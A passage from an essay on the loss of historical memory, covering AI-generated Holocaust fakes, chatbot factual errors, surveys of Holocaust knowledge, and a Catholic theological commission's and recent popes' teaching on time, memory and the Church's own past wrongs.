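The pictures don't fit the idea of amnesia very well either, because the people they fool have lost some of the content of the memory but still feel the emotion. Nobody could make money from Hannelore Kaufmann if people no longer cared about children murdered at Auschwitz. The spammers depend on readers who feel strongly about the Holocaust but don't know enough, or don't take the time, to check a name.

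EDMO's *Holocaust for sale* reports that the museum's spokesman, Pawel Sawicki, warned that the fakes could help deniers. If a denier can point to one victim who never existed, he can ask how many others are invented. Makhortykh describes a more general version of this danger, which researchers call the liar's dividend. Once people know that AI can fake a film, a denier can dismiss a real one as AI-generated.

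Dachau Concentration Camp Memorial Site's *Consistent Action Against AI-generated Holocaust Distortions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) is an open letter of 13 January from German memorials, museums and archives. In the full text, which the Arolsen Archives also published, the signatories distinguish "content farms" run for advertising revenue from people who want to dilute the facts or swap the roles of victim and perpetrator. They ask platforms to label all AI-generated content, to look for distortions without waiting for complaints, and to stop paying the accounts that post them. Daily Tribune's *AI slop presents revisionist Holocaust take* (2026) reported that Germany's culture minister, Wolfram Weimer, supported the call for labels.

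The signatories also say that users increasingly doubt authentic documents. That is plausible, and people who work at memorials are likely to notice it early, but the letter contains no measurements. Removing payments seems the most promising of their demands, because it would address the spammers' motive. It would do little about committed deniers, who were publishing pamphlets long before online content could earn them money.

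### Errors that nobody intended

A language model can also falsify the past when its user only wants to know what happened. Makhortykh reports that ChatGPT described a "Holocaust by drowning", supposedly an organised Nazi campaign to murder Jews in rivers and lakes. The model seems to have made this up by analogy with the "Holocaust by bullets", historians' name for the mass shootings. When researchers asked Google's Bard about a massacre at Liubar in Ukraine in 1941, its answer included details from the better-known one at Babyn Yar, and so was wrong about how the victims died and whether Ukrainian collaborators took part.

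The answers came from 2023 models, and current models are far more accurate on history. But Makhortykh also identifies a problem that better accuracy won't necessarily solve. Companies often favour a few trusted sources to keep out Holocaust denial, and users then see only the best-known parts of the story. When researchers typed "Holocaust" into search engines, between 60 and 80 per cent of the top image results showed Auschwitz-Birkenau. About one in six of the murdered Jews died there. Many of the others died in ditches near their own towns, and few of those places are widely recognised.

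This is close to the standardisation that the Commission fears in paragraph 71. But the same technology also shows different people different accounts of the past. In 2020 and 2021, between 8 and 14 per cent of the top ten results on Yandex and Bing promoted Holocaust denial when researchers searched for "Holocaust" in Cyrillic script. None did in 2021 when they searched in Latin script. When researchers put 74 questions about the Holocaust in Ukraine to chatbots, Bard declined to answer 1 per cent of them in English and more than 30 per cent in Russian.

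### Testimony that can answer questions

Digital technology also helps people find and hear the victims. The Arolsen Archives in Germany hold information on about 17.5 million people whom the Nazis persecuted. Archivists there have used AI to help index prisoner and transfer lists that were very slow to process by hand. Indexing lets a grandchild look up a prisoner's name that was stored but almost impossible to find.

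In *Dimensions in Testimony*, a project of the USC Shoah Foundation, visitors question a recording of a survivor, and software matches each question to an answer the survivor recorded in advance. *Tell me, Inge* does the same with the survivor Inge Auerbacher and adds animations that she and her relatives helped develop. Socrates complained that written words cannot answer questions, but these recordings can answer questions similar to those an interviewer asked while the survivor was alive.

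They differ from the Facebook posts because the software selects from things a real person said. It can make a poor selection, but it cannot attribute a false memory to Auerbacher. Makhortykh still advises teachers to be careful, since there is little evidence that virtual and augmented reality improve learning. He also advises against simulating life in a concentration camp.

Such recordings are becoming more important because the witnesses are dying. The number of living Jewish survivors fell by more than a tenth in a year, from 220,000 to 196,600, according to Jewish News' *Half of Irish adults do not know six million Jews were murdered*, and their median age is 87. This loss would have happened without the internet, and it closely resembles the situation in Judges 2:10.

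### Whether pupils know less history

To find out whether people have forgotten history, researchers need to ask similar questions over many years. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) has done this with American eighth-graders, who are mostly 13 or 14, since 1994. Its history test covers names, dates and places, historical ideas, and the use of primary sources (Education Week, 2023). NCES, the federal statistics agency that runs it, gave the latest test to about 8,000 pupils in 2022.

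The average score, on a scale of 0 to 500, fell from 263 in 2018 to 258 in 2022, and K-12 Dive noted that the decline had begun in 2014. The share of pupils below the lowest benchmark, "Basic", rose from 29 per cent in 2014 to 40 per cent in 2022, according to LA School Report. Pupils near the top of the range did about as well as before, so the fall was concentrated among lower-scoring pupils.

Over the longer period from 1994 to 2022, however, NAEP reports no significant change in the average score, even though most pupils in 1994 had never used the web and those in 2022 had grown up with smartphones. NAEP also found that the 2022 pupils scored higher than those of 1994 on democracy and on America's role in the world, and lower on culture and technology.

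Scores were higher in 2014 than in either 1994 or 2022, so the spread of the web did not bring a steady decline. The fall after 2014 could fit the spread of smartphones and social media among teenagers in the 2010s, but it could also fit other explanations. In 2022, 68 per cent of pupils said they were taking a class mainly about US history, down from 72 per cent in 2018, according to District Administration. The pandemic also closed schools between those years, but a member of NAEP's governing board pointed out in Piedmont Exedra's *Latest national test results underscore declining knowledge of U.S. history and civics* that scores had fallen by a similar amount before the pandemic.

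### What adults know about the Holocaust

The Claims Conference, which negotiates compensation for Jewish victims of the Nazis, has commissioned surveys of what adults know about the Holocaust. For *Cross-Country Holocaust Survey Research Key Findings* (2025), a polling firm questioned 1,000 adults online in each of eight countries in November 2023. For the newest edition, *Holocaust Survey Research Key Findings Among Irish Adults* (2026), it questioned another 1,000 in October and November 2025. In the table, the first figure in each pair is the percentage of all adults, and the second is the percentage of those aged 18 to 29.

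| Country | Did not know that six million Jews were killed | Thought the number greatly exaggerated | Had seen denial or distortion on social media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 52 / 53 | 12 / 21 | 38 / 45 |
| France | 64 / 65 | 12 / 33 | 20 / 36 |
| Germany | 49 / 40 | 10 / 13 | 37 / 54 |
| Hungary | 55 / 48 | 16 / 22 | 38 / 48 |
| Ireland | 50 / 54 | 17 / 19 | 32 / 50 |
| Poland | 52 / 53 | 13 / 14 | 47 / 65 |
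| Romania | 66 / 70 | 34 / 53 | 25 / 46 |
| United Kingdom | 53 / 47 | 8 / 11 | 23 / 42 |
| United States | 56 / 54 | 8 / 15 | 33 / 53 |

About half or more of the adults in every country surveyed did not know the number, which is a serious gap. But young adults, who have spent the largest share of their lives online, were not much less likely to know it than adults overall. In Germany, Hungary, Britain and the United States, they were slightly more likely to know it. The margin of error is about three points for all adults and larger for young adults, so most of these differences mean little.

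In every country, young adults were more likely than other adults to think the number was exaggerated. In Germany they were only slightly more likely to think so, and they were also more likely to know the number. The German result doesn't fit a simple version of the Commission's mechanism, in which people first forget and then believe deniers. Some of these young people have apparently heard both the number and the claim that it is false.

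Young people could easily hear that claim on social media, but it was not most widely believed where they reported seeing the most denial or distortion online. Young Poles were the most likely to report seeing it, and few of them thought the number exaggerated. Young French people were the least likely to report seeing it, and a third thought the number exaggerated. One weakness of this comparison is that people who believe a distorted account won't recognise it as distortion, so they won't report it.

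The most alarming figure comes from France, where 46 per cent of young adults had not heard of the "Shoah". Pollsters there used that word, so some of these young adults may know about the genocide under another name.

These surveys cannot show a decline by themselves, because nobody asked the same questions in the same countries in 1970. The United States does have an earlier survey, from 2020, in which 63 per cent of people aged 18 to 39 did not know the number and 48 per cent could not name a camp, according to The Conversation's *Many young people still lack basic knowledge of the Holocaust*. In 2023, the figures for Americans aged 18 to 29 were 54 and 48 per cent. The age groups differ, but there is no sign that knowledge got worse.

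### A false alarm about young Americans

In December 2023 an online poll found that 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that "the Holocaust is a myth". Newspapers around the world reported it. The Economist's *One in five young Americans thinks the Holocaust is a myth* suggested that social media might be part of the explanation.

The result was probably wrong. In January 2024, Pew Research Center asked 5,140 adults the same question in the same words (*Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results*, 2024). It had recruited its panel by choosing home addresses at random, whereas anyone who saw an advertisement could have joined the earlier kind of poll. Only 3 per cent of under-30s agreed, the same as in every other age group.

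Pew's researchers blame "bogus respondents", who click through surveys as fast as they can to earn a reward and often claim to be young. In an earlier opt-in survey, 12 per cent of supposed under-30s said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. Bogus respondents distort the results most when the true figure is very small. If 3 per cent of young adults really agree with a statement, but one respondent in ten is bogus and half of those tick "agree", the poll will show nearly 8 per cent.

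This matters for the Irish survey, in which 9 per cent of young adults agreed that the Holocaust is a myth and did not happen. The Claims Conference's key findings give the sample size and dates but not how the firm recruited participants. The figure may be right, but Pew found the largest errors in estimates like this one, of rare opinions among young people. The knowledge questions are less vulnerable to such errors, because half the population got them wrong and a few careless answers would not change that share much.

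### Interest in the past, and the search for a digital cause

People who don't know much about the Holocaust still want others to learn about it. In the nine countries covered by the Claims Conference's *Cross-Country Holocaust Survey*, between 90 and 96 per cent of adults agreed that it is important to keep teaching it, in part so that it doesn't happen again. Although agreeing is easy, and people may support lessons they would never attend themselves, the reason they endorsed connects a past event to a future danger, which someone in a closed present would be unlikely to do.

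Questions about what people do are more revealing. For *The Presence of the Past* (1998), the historians Roy Rosenzweig and David Thelen surveyed Americans by telephone in 1994. More than half had visited a history museum or historic site in the previous year, and over a third had looked into their family's history. Many felt closest to the past at family gatherings and most distant from it in history lessons at school. A test like NAEP's would not measure much of this interest. Repeating the survey today would show whether people are still as interested after thirty years of the web.

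None of the surveys described here isolates the effect of digital technology. To do that, researchers would have to change people's use of technology, or find places where it changed at different times, and then test people's knowledge of the past. Hunt Allcott and colleagues did the first part in 2018, when they paid some Facebook users to leave the site for four weeks. Those who left knew less about current news than those who stayed. The researchers did not ask about history, but the result gives reason not to assume that people learn more when they spend less time online.

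American schools could provide a better test, because states have restricted pupils' phones in different years. The 2022 NAEP history sample was too small to give results for individual states. *Improving U.S. History and Civics Education for Students Begins with the States* (Snow and Infante-Green, 2026) calls for NAEP to report state results. Researchers could then see whether scores rose after each state restricted phones.

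## The Christian account of time offered in reply

In paragraph 72 of "Quo vadis, humanitas?", the International Theological Commission proposes a remedy without waiting for evidence of this kind. It writes that people who feel history speeding up need to recover its "origin and ultimate goal", and that they can experience both in the present. This can seem odd at first, since an origin is normally in the past and a goal in the future.

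The claim rests on the Incarnation. Christians believe that God made the world and that the world is on its way to him. If God was, for some thirty years, a man whom people could meet, then the origin and the goal of history have both been within history. Christians also believe that Jesus rose from the dead, so they think people can still meet him, for example in prayer or at Mass. The Commission adds that people still live in ordinary time, with a past to learn from, a present to act in and a future to expect.

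### An event with a date

In paragraph 73, the Commission takes up Paul's statement in Galatians that God sent his Son in the "fullness of time". The Commission places that fullness at a particular point in the middle of history. Luke's Gospel dates the preaching of John the Baptist to the fifteenth year of the emperor Tiberius, and the creed includes the name of a Roman governor, Pontius Pilate. Such a faith needs historical memory. It is also vulnerable in a way that the moral of a fable is not, because it would not survive proof that Jesus never lived.

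If the decisive event has already happened, it is hard to see why history continues. In *Christ and Time* (1946), the Protestant theologian Oscar Cullmann compared history after that event to the period between the battle that decides a war and the enemy's surrender, which may come much later. The soldiers still have to fight, and some will die, but they fight differently because they know how the war will end.

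The Commission also distinguishes the end of history from its conclusion. Work on a bridge can end because the money runs out or because the bridge is finished. In the second case, the end gives a point to all the earlier work. The Commission means an end of this second kind, and regards it as the answer to the "bad infinity" of time without a goal. But it says that the fulfilment will meet human hopes "in an unimaginable way", so nobody can claim to know which events are bringing it closer.

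Belief that history has a goal can make people careless about history itself. In 1844, some followers of the American preacher William Miller left their crops in the fields because they expected Christ to return on 22 October. The Commission replies that the promised fulfilment "in no way detracts" from the value of events now. That follows if the goal completes what people have done, but not if God clears it away and starts again, which is roughly what Miller's followers expected.

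### Mary's song

The Commission's example is the Magnificat, which Mary sings while pregnant with Jesus. She begins with her own situation, in which God "has done great things for me". She then looks to the future, when all generations will call her blessed, and to the past, when God showed mercy to generation after generation and lifted up the lowly. The Commission says that by accepting the angel's message, Mary let God's grace "expand" her present in both directions.

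Past, present and future depend on one another. Mary understands what is happening to her because she knows her people's stories. Her song closely resembles the song of Hannah, a childless woman in the First Book of Samuel who prayed for a son and had one. Mary can also expect people not yet born to care about her, because she cares about people who died long before she was born.

The Commission's quotation from the Magnificat stops just before the song's only mention of remembering, where Mary says that God has helped Israel, remembering the mercy he promised to Abraham and his descendants. For a believer, God's remembering means that nothing is permanently lost, even if every witness has died and every server has failed. The Commission leaves out this reply to paragraph 68, which is perhaps the most distinctive one a Christian could give.

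Leo XIV ends his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* with the same song. He notes that Mary sings that God has already scattered the proud and sent the rich away empty, although the Romans still control her country and nothing around her has changed. Leo thinks Mary herself has changed and can now see what was invisible to her before. A sceptic would call this wishful thinking. Leo also thinks the song teaches people to see history from below, through the eyes of the widow, the exile and the wounded child. His reading is more unsettling than the one in paragraph 75, where the Commission mostly emphasises joy.

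Many biblical scholars think that Luke or an early Christian community composed the song. If they are right, it shows how the first Christians thought about time, but not necessarily "Mary's own awareness of history", as the Commission puts it. Either way, reciting it has become a regular act of remembering. Priests, monks and nuns say or sing it every evening, and some now read it from a phone app.

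### Belonging to a people

In paragraphs 90 to 92, the Commission describes a people as a community that forms over time in a particular territory and shares a culture, meaning values, practices and customs. The Commission doesn't say explicitly how a people remembers, but this description suggests that a people's memory lies largely in what its members do together, such as keeping a feast or cooking a dish for a funeral.

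The Commission adds that there is no identity without belonging to a people, "even if experienced critically". A German who is ashamed of what the country did in 1938, for example, belongs to it through that shame, since someone with no connection to Germany could not be ashamed in the same way.

In paragraph 92, the Commission warns against looking for unity only in ethnicity, language or a closed territory, and against dissolving a people into an anonymous global culture, which leaves it exposed to markets and finance. The Commission's own definition comes a little close to the first mistake, because Jews and Roma have remained peoples for centuries without a territory of their own. The definition also fits rather badly for a child in Malmö with a Bosnian grandmother, who belongs to at least two peoples that remember different wars. In paragraph 113, the Commission allows for migration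 and new languages, but it does not say what she should do when their histories conflict.

### History from the side of the victims

Belonging to a people gives its members a story, and people usually prefer stories in which their own side behaved well. The Commission counters this preference in paragraph 97 by asking readers to look at history "from the perspective of the victims". It argues that history consists of what people suffered as well as what they did, and that faith in progress alone risks "trampling over the corpses of the defeated". This is much closer to Metz's dangerous memory than anything in paragraphs 65 to 75.

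The argument has consequences for the goal of history. Even if people eventually built a just and peaceful society that lasted for ever, it would do nothing for the neighbour who died after helping Amra's family. The Commission says that there can be no fulfilment of history "without justice for the victims". Since most victims are dead, only God could give them justice, and in paragraph 98 the Commission links the hope for such justice to faith in eternal life. Benedict XVI made the same connection in his 2007 encyclical *Spe salvi*, where he called the question of justice the strongest argument for believing in eternal life.

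The need for justice is a strong argument for wanting eternal life to exist, but it can't settle whether eternal life exists.

### What this asks anyone to do

Paragraphs 72 to 75 contain no rules for platforms or archives and no advice to schools. They do not settle, for example, whether a newspaper should let the Internet Archive copy its pages. Two popes have made more practical proposals.

Francis (2024) wrote his *Letter on the Renewal of the Study of Church History* mainly for people who train priests, though he said that everybody needs a renewed sense of history. His diagnosis is very close to that of paragraph 68. He complained that people tend to flatten their view of things into "a present without a past". But he put more of the blame on ideologues, who find young people easier to lead when they have no use for history, and he thought people were "flooded with 'memories'", many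 of them false or manufactured to exclude others, while history itself was missing.

Francis therefore turned to historians, whose methods can expose a false memory. He made several specific requests:

- Students should learn to read the sources themselves. Few learn how to read early Christian texts such as the *Letter to Diognetus*, which the Commission quotes at length in paragraph 82.
- Teachers should not treat Church history as an appendix to theology, or separate it from the history of the societies around the Church.
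- Historians should recover the lives, defeats and sufferings of people whose voices went unheard.
- Study should mean more than the "cut and paste" of internet summaries.

Anyone could follow this advice, and it would help people check claims and sources when victims or massacres are invented. But Francis set no minimum number of hours and no examination to enforce it, so a seminary could praise the letter without changing anything.

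In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo names a cause of forgetting that the Commission does not list. He writes in paragraph 191 that historical memory is being lost as first-hand accounts of the Holocaust and the world wars disappear. He worries that leaders with no living memory of war may find it easier to start one. In the next paragraph, he adds that algorithms that reward conflict make this worse.

Leo's proposals for schools concern the pace of learning. He says that lessons about AI should teach pupils when not to use it, since quick answers can extinguish the desire to ask questions. Schools should make room for silence, reading and in-depth study, and should not try to keep up with the digital world. This fits the experiments in which people remembered more when something made them pay attention to their work. But in his paragraphs on schools, he says nothing specific about history lessons,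 which would be the obvious place to start.

He is more specific about victims. In paragraph 79, he writes that justice after war, colonialism or discrimination may include "processes of healing for collective memory", along with changing unjust laws and supporting people who still bear the consequences. He could have in mind something like South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which took statements from about 21,000 victims of apartheid-era abuses. He also says that painful events need both history, to recount the facts, and memory, to bear witness to what people lived through. He wants the Church to be "a place of living memory for victims". When he calls for rules on platforms, he asks that they protect children and be open about how they select content, but does not mention keeping records of the past.

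Leo returned to the subject on 19 June 2026, in *Greetings to the Participants in the "Borgo Laudato Si' Dialogues"*. According to the Holy See Press Office's *Audience with the Participants in the 'Borgo Laudato Si' Dialogues'* (2026), the participants had been meeting at Castel Gandolfo, the papal estate outside Rome, but he received them in the Vatican. He told them that the world today seems "forgetful of its historical roots", and read out a passage from his encyclical about a false pragmatism that urges people to sever those roots. He used the term "historical nihilism" for the belief that the atrocities of the twentieth century can never happen again. People can know the dates of every atrocity and still hold this belief, because they lack the sense that the past could be a warning to them, and more facts alone won't supply it.

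The address contains no programme beyond "small and steadfast acts of fidelity". Leo was more practical in a letter on Christian archaeology. According to Omnes, a Catholic magazine, he wrote that the Church must "educate people in memory" without turning its life into a cult of the past. Zeale, a Catholic news site, reports that he asked bishops and teachers to encourage young people to study archaeology.

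### Accepting the diagnosis without the cure

An unbeliever can agree that people are losing their sense of history and still think that history has no overall goal. The Commission says in paragraph 73 that its account meets a need, because peoples want to understand events as part of a larger process that has meaning. An unbeliever can grant the need and point out that it is not evidence that such a process exists.

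Unbelievers can also choose goals within history, such as ending slavery or preventing another genocide. In paragraph 70, the Commission criticises people who want no goal at all, "whether immanent or much less transcendent", which implies that a goal within history is better than none. But it objects that such goals come too late to help the dead. An unbeliever has to admit this but can answer that the living still owe the dead the truth about what happened to them. Nearly everything Francis asked for in 2024 could be done for this reason alone.

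In *Memory and Reconciliation* (2000), its earlier text on the faults of the Church's past, the Commission invited unbelievers to take part in coming to terms with the past, writing that in the West this involves "believers and non-believers alike" in a common commitment.

Whether the Christian remedy works is partly a question of fact. If it does, Christians should remember history better than other people. The Holocaust surveys are only a crude test of this, because the published results compare countries rather than believers and unbelievers, but they give the Commission little support. Adults in Poland, one of the most Catholic countries in Europe, were no more likely to know the number of murdered Jews than adults in Germany, where far fewer people go to church. Schooling and guilt in Germany may explain the result, but if so, they can preserve much of a society's historical memory without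 any shared account of eternity.

### One history and many memories

In July 1562, the Franciscan friar Diego de Landa burned a large number of Maya books at Maní in Yucatán because he thought they contained superstition and the devil's lies. Only four Maya books are known to survive. Landa believed that all history led to Christ, and he destroyed much of another people's memory to serve that belief.

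The Commission rejects this use of the belief. In paragraph 74, it says the unity of history in Christ does not flatten local histories or standardise their riches. It quotes John Paul II's teaching that the Holy Spirit is at work in the history, cultures and religions of peoples, and compares God's gifts to seeds that people must cultivate. A Christian who accepted this would have a religious reason to preserve the Maya books, since God might have been at work among the people who wrote them.

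But the Commission includes a condition in paragraph 71, where it says that the Gospel does not impose a single dominant culture and that it promotes all cultures, "or dimensions of them, that are authentically human". Somebody has to decide which dimensions those are, and Landa believed he was burning only those that were not authentically human.

The Commission could fairly reply that everyone needs some such standard. Respect for Aztec culture does not require anyone to approve of its human sacrifices. A person who refused to judge any culture could not condemn Landa either, because he too acted on the beliefs of his culture. The condition in paragraph 71 is therefore reasonable, but it offers weak protection when the people who apply it also hold the power. A stronger safeguard would be to keep a culture's records even when one rejects its practices. Landa's own case shows the value of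 such records, because scholars in the twentieth century used his later notes on the Maya calendar and script to help decipher the writing he had tried to destroy.

The Magnificat raises a subtler difficulty, because Mary was a Jew singing about God's promise to Abraham and his descendants. The Commission says her song echoes the experience of "the entire people of God", a phrase that Christians also use for the Church. For most of Christian history, theologians taught that the Church had replaced Israel and inherited its promises. The Second Vatican Council turned away from that teaching in 1965, but a Jewish reader may still feel that Christians have taken over a Jewish story and given it an ending the Jewish people never accepted.

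Paragraph 74 cannot remove this disagreement. The Commission can promise not to erase other peoples' memories, but anyone who believes that all history has one goal will interpret those memories in ways those peoples may reject. Secular believers in progress do the same to Christians when they treat the Middle Ages as a delay.

### Does the Church remember its own wrongs?

In the passage on memory, the Commission explains why prosperous, scientific and commercial societies forget, but gives no example of the Church forgetting. It had examined that subject in *Memory and Reconciliation* (March 2000), where it found that no pope before Paul VI had asked forgiveness for the Church's past. Adrian VI admitted in 1522 that the Roman court was guilty of "abominations" and lies, but did not ask for pardon.

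The text sets out how the Church should judge past wrongs. Historians first have to establish what people did and said. Theologians then ask whether it was compatible with the Gospel and, if not, whether the people involved could have known this at the time. The Church of today has something to make amends for only if they could have known. The Commission holds that personal guilt ends when the guilty die, but that the harm may continue and burden their descendants. To "purify" memory means to make a new and rigorous judgement of what happened and, on that basis, to remove the resentment and violence the past has left behind, without deleting anything.

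John Paul II asked God's forgiveness for the sins of believers a few days later, on the first Sunday of Lent. Anton Štrukelj, who had helped draft the Commission's text, quotes the Pope's appeal in *The Purification of Memory*: "Let us forgive and ask forgiveness!" Beliefnet (2000), however, carried a report that Cardinal Roger Etchegaray, who led preparations for the jubilee year, had warned against "spectacular self-flagellation".

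In *Memory and Reconciliation*, the Commission says that the Church confesses herself a sinner, but "not as a subject who sins". She takes on the weight of what her sons and daughters did, as a mother might. Catholics say this because they believe that Christ makes the Church holy, but the document's weakness is that this distinction makes it easy to remember a wrong without remembering that an institution committed it. If a pope signs a document that permits slavery and his officials send it out under his seal, it is odd to describe this only as the failing of one of her sons. Prusak (2013), a theologian at Villanova University, raised concerns in *Theological Considerations* about the text's view of the Church and how it interprets the past.

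Leo went further in paragraph 176 of *Magnifica Humanitas*. He wrote that Church institutions had owned slaves, and that the Holy See had intervened several times to regulate and legitimise subjugation, including in some cases the enslavement of "infidels". In a note he named four papal bulls issued between 1435 and 1455. In one, *Dum Diversas*, Nicholas V allowed the king of Portugal to reduce Muslims and pagans to perpetual servitude. The earliest, *Sicut Dudum*, is a strange choice because it is best known for ordering slavers to free captives from the Canary Islands. Leo also noted that as late as 1866 the Vatican's doctrinal office had declined to condemn slavery completely. He called this history "a wound in Christian memory" and asked for pardon in the name of the Church.

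Leo added that people should not judge the past as though later moral standards had always been available. This is the third of the Commission's tests from 2000, and here it counts against the Church. In about 380, the bishop Gregory of Nyssa preached that nobody could buy or sell a human being, because human beings are made in the image of God. A Christian could therefore have known, more than a thousand years before *Dum Diversas*, that slavery was wrong. The argument was in the Church's libraries, but the popes who issued the bulls did not act on it.

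Something similar happened with the sexual abuse of children. In paragraph 138, Leo thanks the journalists who brought abuse to light and says that the Church must not wait for others to force it to face the truth. Others did have to force the archdiocese of Boston, which had kept files on abusive priests for decades while its officials moved some of those priests from parish to parish. In 2002, the *Boston Globe* published what was in the files after going to court to have them opened.
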